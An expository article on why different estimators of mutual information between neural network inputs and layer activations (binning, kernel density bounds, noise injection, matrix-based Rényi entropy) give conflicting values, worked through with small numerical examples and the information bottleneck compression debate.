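# Why mutual information estimates for neural network representations disagree, and what that means for comparing models

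## What mutual information is and why it is measured inside neural networks

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, is the amount by which learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a series of numerical steps called layers. Machine learning researchers use mutual information to measure how much information each layer retains about the input and how much it carries about the correct answer. Different measurement methods give very different figures for the same network, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from those figures about how networks learn.

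### Entropy and mutual information in bits

Learning that an event of probability p has happened brings log₂(1/p) bits of information. A fair coin landing heads brings one bit, a one-in-eight event brings three, and an event that was certain anyway brings none. The logarithm makes the information from independent events add up. Scarlett (2025), in the university notes *CS5275 Lecture 8*, lists five natural requirements of this kind, and only the logarithm meets them all. The entropy of a variable T is the average of this quantity over the values T can take:

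H(T) = Σ p(t) · log₂(1/p(t))

The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits and base e gives natural units, or nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Papers on neural networks use both units, so a value of 2 in one paper and 1.39 in another can be the same amount of mutual information.

Most of what follows uses a small example. Let X be one of four equally likely pictures, two of cats (a and b) and two of dogs (c and d). Let T be a reading taken from the picture, with possible values low, middle and high. The table gives the probability of each combination of picture and reading.

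| | T = low | T = middle | T = high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = a (cat) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| X = b (cat) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| X = c (dog) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| X = d (dog) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Cats always read low. Dogs read middle or high, as if on the toss of a coin. The entropy of the reading comes from the bottom row: H(T) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. The conditional entropy H(T|X) is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, for someone who already knows X. That is zero for the two cats and one bit for the two dogs, so H(T|X) = 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the difference:

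I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit

The half bit subtracted comes from the coin toss, which has nothing to do with the picture. Starting from the picture instead gives the same answer. Four equally likely pictures have an entropy of 2 bits, and any reading leaves two of them possible, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit. This symmetry always holds, so I(X;T) can never exceed the entropy of either variable.

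Several estimation methods use a third way to calculate mutual information, which compares the actual probability of each combination with the probability it would have if X and T were independent. If they were independent, "a and low" would have probability ¼ × ½ = 1/8. Its actual probability is 1/4, twice as much. The ratio is also 2 for every other combination that can occur in this table. Mutual information is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, so here it is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

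### A layer as a variable, and an estimate as a guess

In a neural network, T stands for one layer's activations, the numbers that its units produce for a given input. Researchers treat the whole list of numbers, which may have three entries or many thousands, as a single variable and call it the layer's representation. T is random because the input X is drawn at random from the data. If Y is the label, meaning the correct answer for X, each layer has a mutual information with the input, I(X;T), and with the label, I(T;Y).

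Most trained networks are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same representation. X then determines T, so H(T|X) = 0 and the formula reduces to I(X;T) = H(T). *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) starts from this identity to study networks whose units output only 0 or 1. The example becomes deterministic if dog c always reads middle and dog d always reads high. I(X;T) is then 1.5 bits. The information about the label "cat or dog" is 1 bit, the maximum possible. The extra half bit separates one dog from the other, which the task does not require.

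The calculations above used known probabilities, but nobody knows the probabilities for a real network. Instead, a researcher feeds in N inputs, collects N activation vectors and uses a procedure called an estimator to calculate an estimate from them. Papers often write this estimate as Î(X;T) to distinguish it from the true value. The simplest procedure is the plug-in estimate, which uses observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. Suppose that six draws from the deterministic example give three low readings, two middle and one high. The plug-in estimate is then 1.46 bits, while the true value is 1.5. The error is small because T has only three possible values. A real layer can produce an astronomical number of different vectors, so each vector in a sample may well appear only once.

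### Why the measure appeals to people who compare models

The first reason to use mutual information is that it does not change under invertible relabelling. If T is replaced by anything from which T can be recovered exactly, I(X;T) stays the same. In the example, renaming low, middle and high as 7, −3 and 100, multiplying every activation by ten or shuffling the order of the units leaves I(X;T) at 1.5 bits. The renaming and the multiplication would both change the distances between activation vectors. This property matters because separately trained networks may encode the same content on different scales or in different units. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, add that, up to a constant factor, mutual information is the only measure that satisfies several natural conditions on what "informative" should mean.

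The second attraction is the data processing inequality, which states that further processing cannot add information. If Z depends on X only through T, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;T). To prove this, note that learning T in addition to Z cannot increase uncertainty about X, and that once T is known, Z adds nothing. So H(X|Z) ≥ H(X|T,Z) = H(X|T), and subtracting both ends from H(X) gives the inequality. Invariance follows because, if T and Z can each be computed from the other, the inequality holds in both directions and I(X;T) = I(X;Z).

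This theorem applies to a network because each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) pointed out in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that information about the label lost in one layer cannot be recovered in a later one. The same holds for information about the input. If a second layer in the example merges middle and high into one value, I(X;T) falls from 1.5 bits to 1, and no later layer can distinguish the two dogs.

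Both properties belong to the true quantity, and an estimate may lack either one. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), a review of the field, describes an experiment by Schiemer and Ye on a network in which a layer of two units feeds a layer of twelve. Throughout training, the estimated information about the input was higher in the twelve-unit layer than in the two-unit layer. True mutual information with the input cannot increase from one layer to the next. The estimate was higher because the estimator divided each unit's range into intervals, and the wider layer had more combinations of intervals over which the data could spread.

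### The information bottleneck and the two phases

The practice of measuring layers this way grew out of the information bottleneck, an idea that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published in 1999. In this view, a good representation T contains enough information about the label Y while keeping as little as possible about the input X. Formally, T minimises I(X;T) while I(T;Y) stays above a chosen threshold. Equivalently, it minimises I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y), where a larger β puts more weight on the label. In the cat-and-dog example, a reading with three values keeps the full bit about the label and 1.5 bits about the input. Merging middle and high still keeps the full bit about the label but only 1 bit about the input, the least any representation can keep without losing information about the label.

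Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this to deep networks. They proposed plotting every layer by its information about the input and its information about the label, on a chart now called the information plane. The first layer of the example would sit at (1.5, 1) and the merged second layer at (1, 1). Their own chart sketched a hypothesised path that they had not measured, but they gave an argument for why the path should matter. With a finite training sample, a representation can appear to hold more information about the label than it really does, and the bound on that excess grows with the number of distinct values the representation takes. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs the network has not seen.

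Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) made these measurements in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Their inputs were twelve binary digits, so they could enumerate all 4,096 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no label. The network had hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units. To estimate probabilities by counting, they divided each unit's output range into 30 intervals and treated all values within an interval as equal. They then plotted each layer on the information plane as training went on. Estimated information about the label rose quickly at first, then estimated information about the input fell slowly over a much longer period. They called the first phase fitting and the second compression, and they linked compression to generalisation.

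The result was surprising because the training objective does not require compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the network using small random batches of examples. Geiger describes the enticing idea that the reason for good generalisation "can simply be read off a chart".

The two-phase claim started the dispute. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with a different activation function, the rule that shapes each unit's output, and the compression phase disappeared. Goldfeld and others then argued that the falling curves could not show a fall in mutual information, because its true value does not change during training in a deterministic network of this kind. Nine years after the original experiment, Nothnagel and Geiger still describe the evidence for a compression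 phase as inconclusive.

### What people want from the numbers

Researchers are still interested in the question, though the two-phase claim has lost support. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) ask how much information about the input each layer preserves, and they draw a parallel with vision. People recognise only about 40 bits of visual information per second, out of a stream of roughly a megabyte per second, so the brain must discard nearly all of it. Other researchers hope these measurements will help them judge a model's quality. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) compared 47 large language models by how much information their representations carry about human preferences, and found a correlation of 0.76 with performance on standard tests.

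Readers would like to be able to say that model A keeps more of its input than model B. Measuring this in bits would give the comparison a concrete meaning. A deterministic layer that holds 9 bits about its input can sort inputs into 2⁹ = 512 equally likely groups, and one that holds 6 bits can sort them into 64. Under this interpretation, the comparison would hold even if the models differed in size, architecture and training data. Saxe and colleagues referred to such a shared scale as a "common currency of mutual information" when they conceded that one of their own estimators did not provide it.

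The 9 and the 6 may reflect the measuring procedure more than the models. For one layer and 10,000 inputs, the estimate is 0 bits if the intervals are wide enough to put every activation vector in the same cell, and log₂ 10,000, about 13.3 bits, if they are narrow enough to give each vector its own cell. The true I(X;T) doesn't provide a useful target between these figures, because in an ordinary deterministic network it is typically either infinite or a constant that depends on the data and not on what the network has learned. Other estimators avoid intervals but have their own biases and upper limits, which change with the sample size and the width of the layer. Geiger concludes that information planes from different estimators are not comparable even when their axes have the same labels, so one paper's 9 bits can't be compared with another paper's 6. This doesn't settle whether a difference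 or a ranking can be trusted when one fixed procedure produces both numbers.

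## Why the true value is infinite or constant in an ordinary network

Researchers usually judge an estimate by its distance from the true value. In an ordinary deterministic network, the true I(X;T) depends on how they model the input. If they treat X as continuous, for example by treating pixel brightness as a real number, I(X;T) is infinite. If they treat X as one of the N examples in a dataset, I(X;T) is log N.

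### Continuous inputs

If a single unit's activation T is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, knowing which half of that range it falls in gives 1 bit of information. All of that information is about X, because X determines T. If the range is divided into 1,024 equal intervals instead, the interval number gives 10 bits about X. By the data processing inequality, T holds at least as much information about X as its interval number does, so I(X;T) is at least 10 bits, and with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ intervals it is at least 1,000 bits. The number of intervals can grow without limit, so I(X;T) is infinite.

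Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reach the same result through differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. Differential entropy falls toward minus infinity as a variable's spread shrinks to zero. Once X is known, T has no spread, so h(T|X) is minus infinity and I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X) is plus infinity. This argument needs T to have a density, and many real layers lack one. For example, in a layer with more units than the input has dimensions, the activation vectors lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the activation space.

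Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, removed that condition. Their proof rests on how fast entropy grows as the cells shrink. With cells of side 1/m, the entropy of a point spread along a line grows like log m, over a square like 2 log m, and over a d-dimensional volume like d log m. The multiplier is the dimension of the distribution, and the proof follows it through the network:

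1. The input starts with its full dimension. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, so its dimension is 784.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix reduces the dimension to the width of the next layer if that layer is narrower, and otherwise leaves it alone. This holds for almost every matrix, since the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of all matrices.
3. The activation function leaves the dimension alone if its slope is positive everywhere, as with tanh and sigmoid, or if it stretches and squeezes distances only by bounded factors, as with leaky ReLU.
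4. The dimension at any layer is therefore the smallest width so far, counting the input. Layers of 1,024, 20 and 20 units have dimensions 784, 20 and 20.
5. Given X, the layer has only one possible value, which has dimension zero. When the dimension is positive without X and zero with it, the mutual information is infinite.

A layer of one unit still has dimension one. Reducing 784 pixel values to a single number discards nearly everything about the picture, yet the true I(X;T) is infinite both before and after, so it does not reflect even a drastic loss of information.

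The theorem does not cover step functions or the ordinary ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Both can map whole regions of the input space to one value, so for some weights the layer takes only finitely many values and I(X;T) is finite.

### A finite dataset

Most published measurements treat the dataset as the whole distribution, with probability 1/N on each example. X then has entropy log N, and I(X;T) cannot exceed it. I(X;T) equals log N whenever the network gives the N examples N different activation vectors, because T then identifies the example.

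A tanh layer almost always gives different inputs different outputs. For example, a single unit with weight w and bias b computes T = tanh(wx + b). If the input X is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3, any nonzero w produces four different outputs because tanh always increases, so I(X;T) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits whether w is 0.3 or 3. In a wider tanh layer, two different inputs x and x′ give the same output only if w·(x − x′) is exactly zero for every unit. If the weights are initialized from a continuous distribution, the probability of this is zero.

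For the 4,096 inputs in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment, log N is 12 bits (8.32 nats). For 10,000 test images, it is 13.3 bits (9.21 nats). The information about the label is also constant. Geiger notes that it equals I(X;Y), which is 1 bit in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment if each input has a fixed label and the two labels are equally common. The true position of every layer on the information plane is then (12, 1) throughout training.

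Measurements at fine resolution are consistent with this. When Saxe and colleagues computed the information at the full precision of the computer's number format, it stayed at 12 bits in most layers. It dropped only in the last and smallest layers, near the end of training, when the tanh outputs were so close to their limits that the format could no longer distinguish them. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) used a much coarser measurement, with only two bins per unit (negative and positive), on a convolutional network, a type designed for images. They still measured about 9.21 nats in every layer throughout training.

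Large language models are in the same position. Their inputs are strings of text from a finite vocabulary, so X is discrete, while the activations are continuous. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard model two different prompts receive different final activation vectors with probability one. The squared distance between the two vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume. Some choice of weights separates the prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. The probability that gradient descent moves a randomly initialised model onto the set where the distance is zero is itself zero.

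They also searched for collisions directly. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two shared a vector in any layer of any model tested. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. Storing the weights at 4-bit or 8-bit precision caused no collisions either. If the 100,000 prompts are equally likely, each of these models has a true I(X;T) of log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, so true mutual information can't distinguish them.

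So if an estimate falls from 10 bits to 7 during training, or gives 9 bits for model A and 6 for model B on the same inputs, the difference comes from something the estimator added. It may still reflect a real property of the network, such as how tightly the activations cluster when the estimator uses binning, but it is not a 3-bit difference in I(X;T). For continuous inputs, Amjad and Geiger advise against estimating mutual information from samples at all, because the estimators have guarantees only when the true value is finite.

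### Adding noise to every hidden unit

The main repair changes the network so that the true value becomes finite and can vary. In the version that Goldfeld and colleagues proposed, each hidden layer produces

T = S + Z

where S is what the layer computes from the layer before it, and Z is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation β, independent for each unit. The next layer receives the noisy T, so the noise is part of the computation and the data processing inequality holds for the noisy layers. The output layer gets no noise.

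Each layer is now a noisy channel. Two inputs whose S values differ by much less than β are almost impossible to distinguish using T, which limits the information T can carry. A tanh unit's output lies between −1 and 1, so with β = 0.01 it can carry at most ½·log₂(1 + 1/β²), about 6.6 bits.

The value is now finite but has no exact formula, so Goldfeld and colleagues built the sample propagation estimator, which estimates the two terms of I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X) separately. For h(T), it runs n inputs through the noisy network and records S for each. Because the noise distribution is known, placing a Gaussian of width β on every recorded S and averaging gives an approximate density for T. The estimator computes the entropy of that density by drawing random points from it and averaging their negative log density. For h(T|X), it runs each input through the network many times, with new noise in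 the earlier layers each time, and computes an entropy from the recorded values in the same way. It then averages these entropies over the inputs and subtracts the result from h(T).

For layers with outputs between −1 and 1, the expected error is at most

(8·cᵈ + d·log(1 + 1/β²)) / (4√n)

where d is the number of units in the layer and c is a fixed constant. Four times as many samples halve the bound. The cᵈ term is the trouble, since it grows exponentially with the width of the layer, and Goldfeld and colleagues show that no estimator can avoid exponential growth. With β around 0.1, their worst-case calculation calls for at least 2^(0.99d) samples. For a layer of 128 units that is about 10³⁸.

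They therefore ran the estimator on small networks, including Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's, whose hidden layers have ten units or fewer. To keep the error within about 0.8 nats, a tenth of the vertical scale of their plot, the theorem required 4 billion samples, more than their computing resources allowed. They tried smaller numbers at a few points along the curve, checked that the estimate stayed stable, and settled on 4 million, beyond which adding samples did not change the results. Since the theorem covers the worst possible distribution, a much smaller number may well be enough. But stability is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the same paper's appendix, there is no empirical test for this estimator's bias, and repeated estimates can agree with each other while all being wrong.

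### How the noise level changes the curve

The tanh unit from the dataset example shows what the noise does. Goldfeld and colleagues trained it to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. The weight starts at zero and grows, and the bias settles at about −2.3 times the weight. The outputs and the resulting information, for three weights along the way, are these:

| Weight | Outputs for −3, −1, 1, 3 | I(X;T), no noise | I(X;T), β = 0.01 |
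|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.920, −0.757, −0.371, 0.207 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 2 bits | about 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 2 bits | about 0.8 bits |

Without noise, the four outputs always differ, even if only in a distant decimal place. With noise, the information first rises from zero as the outputs move apart. It then falls in two steps, a compression phase, as the outputs for −1 and then 1 approach the lower limit of tanh and merge with the output for −3.

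With enough noise, the phase disappears. The outputs for −3, −1 and 1 are then indistinguishable at every weight, so there is nothing left to merge. The information only rises, as the two classes separate. With the same unit, data and training, the information rises and then falls at one noise level but only rises at another.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network behaves similarly. With β = 0.005, Goldfeld and colleagues found clear compression. With β = 0.01, the compression was very mild, although the outputs still clustered. Test accuracy was 97% in both cases.

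### Whose information is it?

Adding noise raises two objections. The noise level is a free choice, and the resulting value describes the noisy network, not the one people use. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) make the second objection in *Information Bottleneck*, arguing that noisy networks are qualitatively different from deterministic ones, so results about them do not carry over to practice.

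Saxe and colleagues illustrate the first objection with a small linear network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. For the analysis only, we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation β = 0.1 to the middle value. If the input is Gaussian with variance 1 and w₁ = 1, the mutual information between the input and the noisy middle value is ½·log₂(1 + 1/0.01), or 3.3 bits. After the rescaling it is 0.5 bits. The two networks compute the same function, but their mutual information differs by almost 3 bits, so adding noise has removed the invariance that made mutual information attractive.

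Goldfeld and colleagues had set conditions for their noise that partly address this. The noise must be part of the network's own operation, it must spread evenly in all directions so that it resembles binning, and the noisy network must stay close to those trained in practice. With noise inside the network, the rescaled pair above would no longer be equivalent, because multiplying w₂ by 10 also amplifies the noise that reaches the output.

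To check the last condition, they trained four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and counted errors on the 10,000 validation images. The figures are averages over eight runs.

| Noise level β in training | Errors |
|---|---|
| none | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

Training with noise up to 0.1 did not reduce classification accuracy, and at low noise levels the internal representations also resembled those of the deterministic network. However, Goldfeld and colleagues switched the noise off at test time, so the table does not show how well the network classifies with the noise on, which is the condition the mutual information describes.

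They recommend tuning the noise level β like other training settings, for the best performance on held-out data. This is sensible, but it does not determine a single value. The MNIST errors are practically the same for β from 0 to 0.1, and in the smaller network accuracy was 97% at both 0.005 and 0.01, although these two levels lead to different conclusions about compression. They also say that they sometimes raise β above the best-performing value because low noise needs more samples, so the choice then depends partly on how many samples the experiment can use. The rule does not help someone compare two finished models that were trained without noise.

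Multiplying each activation by a random factor centred on 1 avoids part of the problem. Dividing the whole layer by 10 then divides the noisy values by 10 as well, so the mutual information stays the same. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (*Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, 2026) prove that I(X;T) is finite under this kind of noise for smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid, extending an earlier proof for ReLU. The noise needs a continuous distribution, so ordinary dropout, which switches units off at random during training, does not qualify. The size of the noise is still a choice. In a toy model by Adilova and colleagues, either tight clusters or strong noise could produce low mutual information, and the cause can't be identified from the value alone.

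### Networks with few activation values

Mutual information can also be finite in a network without noise. In a binary network, where each unit outputs only 0 or 1, a layer of ten units has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so I(X;T) is at most 10 bits. This limit is a property of the network, although a reliable estimate may still need a large sample. Lorenzen and colleagues train networks whose activations have k bits of precision, so each unit takes at most 2ᵏ values, and compute the mutual information on the dataset exactly. The result is informative for small networks, but in networks with many units per layer, even low-precision activations lost no information about which input in the dataset produced them, and the value was log N again. Rounding an ordinary network's activations after training is a similar calculation, but the network never runs on the rounded values.

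## Binning and kernel estimates: how the chosen scale sets the answer

The true I(X;T) of a deterministic layer is infinite or log N, so a researcher who wants an estimate that varies between layers has to treat some different activation vectors as equal or nearly equal. Binning groups vectors into cells, and kernel methods blur each point. In both cases the researcher chooses how close two vectors must be to count as the same, and the estimate depends on that choice.

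### Cut, count, compute

The binning estimate takes three steps:

1. Cut the range of each unit's activation into intervals, or bins. If a layer has d units with B bins each, the bins form Bᵈ cells, one for every combination.
2. Count how many of the N inputs land in each cell, and divide by N to get the cell's observed frequency p̂.
3. Compute the entropy of those frequencies, Î(X;T) = −Σ p̂ log₂ p̂.

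The third step subtracts zero, because a given input always lands in the same cell. To estimate information about the label, the researcher also computes the entropy within each class and subtracts the average from the overall entropy.

Suppose network A has one unit and sends four equally likely inputs to 0.12, 0.14, 0.62 and 0.64. The four values differ, so the true I(X;T) is 2 bits. With bins starting at 0, the estimates are:

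| Bin width | How the four inputs fall | Estimate | Estimate with all activations halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all together | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | two and two | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | two and two | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | all separate | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Halving the activations loses no information, since the next layer can undo it by doubling its weights. But with bins of width 0.5, it lowers the estimate from 1 bit to 0. The estimate also depends on where the bins are placed. If their edges are at 0.13 and 0.63, the original activations fall into three bins that hold one, two and one of the four inputs, and the estimate is 1.5 bits.

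The count includes all four inputs, so the frequencies are exact and none of this is sampling error. The procedure gives the exact mutual information between X and the cell number, which is at most I(X;T) by the data processing inequality. Two researchers with different bins are measuring the information X shares with two different variables, so more data would not make their results agree.

Researchers choose the bins in several ways. Tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 30 bins per unit were each about 0.067 wide. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so Saxe and colleagues trained each ReLU network fully, found the largest activation any unit reached during training, and divided the range up to that maximum into 100 bins. With this method, one unit with an unusually large activation widens the bins for every other unit, and networks with different maxima get different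 bin widths.

The same paper shows that the placement of the bin edges alone can determine whether compression appears. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in a tanh unit's net input, the weighted sum that goes into the tanh function, instead of in its output. This crowds the bins together near output values of −1 and 1. With the new edges, most layers showed no compression, although the network and training procedure were the same ones that had shown it with evenly spaced output bins.

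Another option, which Geiger attributes to Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, is to place the bin edges at percentiles of the activations, separately for each layer and each epoch (one pass through the training data). Rescaling a layer then has no effect on its estimate. The drawback is easiest to see in network A, where two equally filled bins give 1 bit for any four distinct activations, so the estimate would stay the same even if that unit's activations changed.

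### The bin-size sweep, and what extra units do

Goldfeld and colleagues tried a range of bin sizes on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network. As the bins get smaller, the layers' mutual information curves converge to the true value of about 8.3 nats. Larger bins produce the changes during training that earlier papers had plotted.

The estimate for a wide layer reaches log N even with the coarsest bins. For the MNIST convolutional network, it stayed at about 9.21 nats with only two bins per unit because even the narrowest hidden layer has 128 units. Two bins per unit make 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3 × 10³⁸, for 10,000 images, so practically every image gets its own cell.

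Adding one unit to Network A shows the effect. If the new unit outputs the old unit's activation plus 0.37, its values are 0.49, 0.51, 0.99 and 1.01. The new unit is a shifted copy of the old one, so it adds no information. But at bin width 0.5, the two units together put the four inputs into four different cells, so the estimate rises from 1 bit to 2.

In narrow layers, the number of units can instead limit the estimate. A saturated tanh unit, whose outputs are all near −1 or 1, uses only its two outermost bins. A layer of d such units fills at most 2ᵈ cells, which caps the estimate at d bits. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, the caps are therefore 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 bits. Estimates from this network decrease from layer to layer, and Geiger gives the falling number of available cells as a possible explanation. A reader of the information plane could easily interpret that decrease as progressive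 forgetting.

### Kernel density estimates

Bins have hard edges, so with width 0.5, the values 0.49 and 0.51 fall into different bins, while 0.01 and 0.49 share one. Kernel density estimation replaces these edges with a smooth transition by adding Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every unit of the layer. The researcher adds this noise only when analyzing the trained network, so it never reaches the next layer, unlike the noise that Goldfeld and colleagues built into their networks.

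Each of the N activation vectors is now the centre of a Gaussian cloud, and the density of T + ε is the average of the N clouds. The mutual information is h(T + ε) − h(ε). The second term has a simple formula but the first does not, since no exact expression exists for the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, derived bounds on it that need only the distances between pairs of centres. For a layer with activation vectors t₁, …, t_N they give

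lower bound: −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 8σ²) ]

upper bound: −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

The expression in square brackets is a soft version of the cell frequency p̂. It is the share of inputs near input i, with each input given a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. If every input is far from all the others, the share is 1/N and the bound is log N. If all inputs coincide, the share is 1 and the bound is 0. With m tight, well-separated clusters of equal size, both bounds give log m.

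The two bounds differ because Kolchinsky and Tracey's general formula accepts any reasonable measure of distance between two clouds. They proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio of one density to the other, gives an upper bound. The Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much the clouds overlap, gives a lower one. For network A the bounds are:

| σ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
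|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 0.01 | 1.32 bits | 1.82 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.94 bits | 1.01 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.09 bits | 0.32 bits |

The bounds almost meet at σ = 0.1, where the noise merges the neighbours 0.12 and 0.14 but leaves the two pairs clearly apart. At σ = 0.01, the noise is half as wide as the gap between neighbours, so it only partly merges them, and the bounds are half a bit apart. Kolchinsky and Tracey found the same pattern in simulations with 100 Gaussians in ten dimensions, where the bounds were tight when the centres nearly coincided or lay far apart, and looser in between. Tight bounds closely determine the information in T + ε for one σ, but they are not evidence that this σ was a sensible choice.

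The lower bound equals the upper bound computed with σ doubled, and halving all the activations has the same effect as doubling σ. So when network A's activations are halved, its upper bound at σ = 0.1 drops to 0.94 bits, which was its lower bound before halving.

Some studies use a simpler kernel estimate of h(T + ε), which takes the average log density at the centres alone. Kolchinsky and Tracey show that it is always d/2 nats below their upper bound, where d is the number of units. For a layer of 20 units the gap is 10 nats, more than the entropy of 10,000 equally likely images. The gap depends only on d, so it cancels when a layer is compared with itself at another time, but not when layers of different widths are compared. With uniform noise, where each cloud is a box of the same size, the upper bound gives log N for any set of distinct centres, even if the boxes overlap almost completely,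 while the lower bound still works well.

The number of units also affects the estimate, because ‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² is a sum over units. Saxe and colleagues used a noise variance σ² of 0.1 on an MNIST network whose first hidden layer has 1,024 units and whose next three have 20 each. If the activations for two images differ by 0.1 in every unit, their weight in the upper bound is 0.95 in a layer with a single unit, so the images count as nearly the same. With 20 units the weight is 0.37, and with 1,024 units it is about 10⁻²², so they count as completely different.

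Saxe and colleagues applied both methods to their MNIST networks, with a bin width of 0.5. Geiger points out that the kernel method's upper bound often lies below the binning estimate for the same layer. The two results are compatible because the kernel bound is for the information in T + ε, the binning estimate is for the information in the cell number, and neither quantity limits the other.

### Entropy from a similarity matrix

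A third group of studies starts from the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon's that has an adjustable order α:

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) · log₂ Σ pᵅ

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. For the probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, the ordinary entropy is 1.81 bits and the Rényi entropy of order 2 is 1.68 bits. The matrix-based version does without probabilities. Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory*, and Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, both apply it to neural networks. It works like this:

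1. For every pair of inputs, compute the similarity of their activation vectors, exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖²/σ²). It is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for distant ones.
2. Arrange the similarities in an N × N matrix and divide by N. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix A are never negative and add up to 1, as probabilities do.
3. Put the eigenvalues into the entropy formula in place of the probabilities. The result is S(A).
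4. Build a second matrix from the similarities between the inputs themselves, for example between the pixels of two images. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry and rescale the product to get a joint entropy.
5. Add the two separate entropies and subtract the joint entropy.

For network A, a very wide kernel makes all similarities 1, which leaves one nonzero eigenvalue and an entropy of 0. A very narrow one makes all four inputs dissimilar, which gives four eigenvalues of 1/4 and an entropy of 2 bits. The kernel density estimate gives the same values at these extremes but differs in between. If σ gives neighbours a similarity of 0.5 and inputs in different pairs a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, and S(A) is 1.81 bits. With the same similarities, the upper bound of the kernel density method is 1.42 bits. The two methods compute different functions of the same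 distances, so more data would not make them agree.

The result also depends on how the researcher measures similarity between inputs. If the input kernel treats all four pictures as completely dissimilar, the mutual information for this layer is 1.81 bits. If it gives each neighbouring pair of pictures a similarity of 0.5, the mutual information is 1.67 bits, even though the layer is the same. Binning doesn't depend on input similarity, because it uses only the identity of each input. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried input kernel widths from 2 to 16, found consistent results between 4 and 12, and used 8.

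They defend the method as more robust in wide layers, because the dimension of the data does not appear in a known bound on its error. But the bound covers only the gap between the matrix quantity computed on a sample and the same quantity for the whole population, so it gives no guarantee about Shannon mutual information. It also requires α above 1, whereas Wickstrøm and colleagues computed their estimates with the limiting formula for α = 1. Batch size also limits the estimate, to at most 6.64 bits for the batches of 100 images that Wickstrøm and colleagues used and 7 bits for the batches of 128 that Yu and colleagues used.

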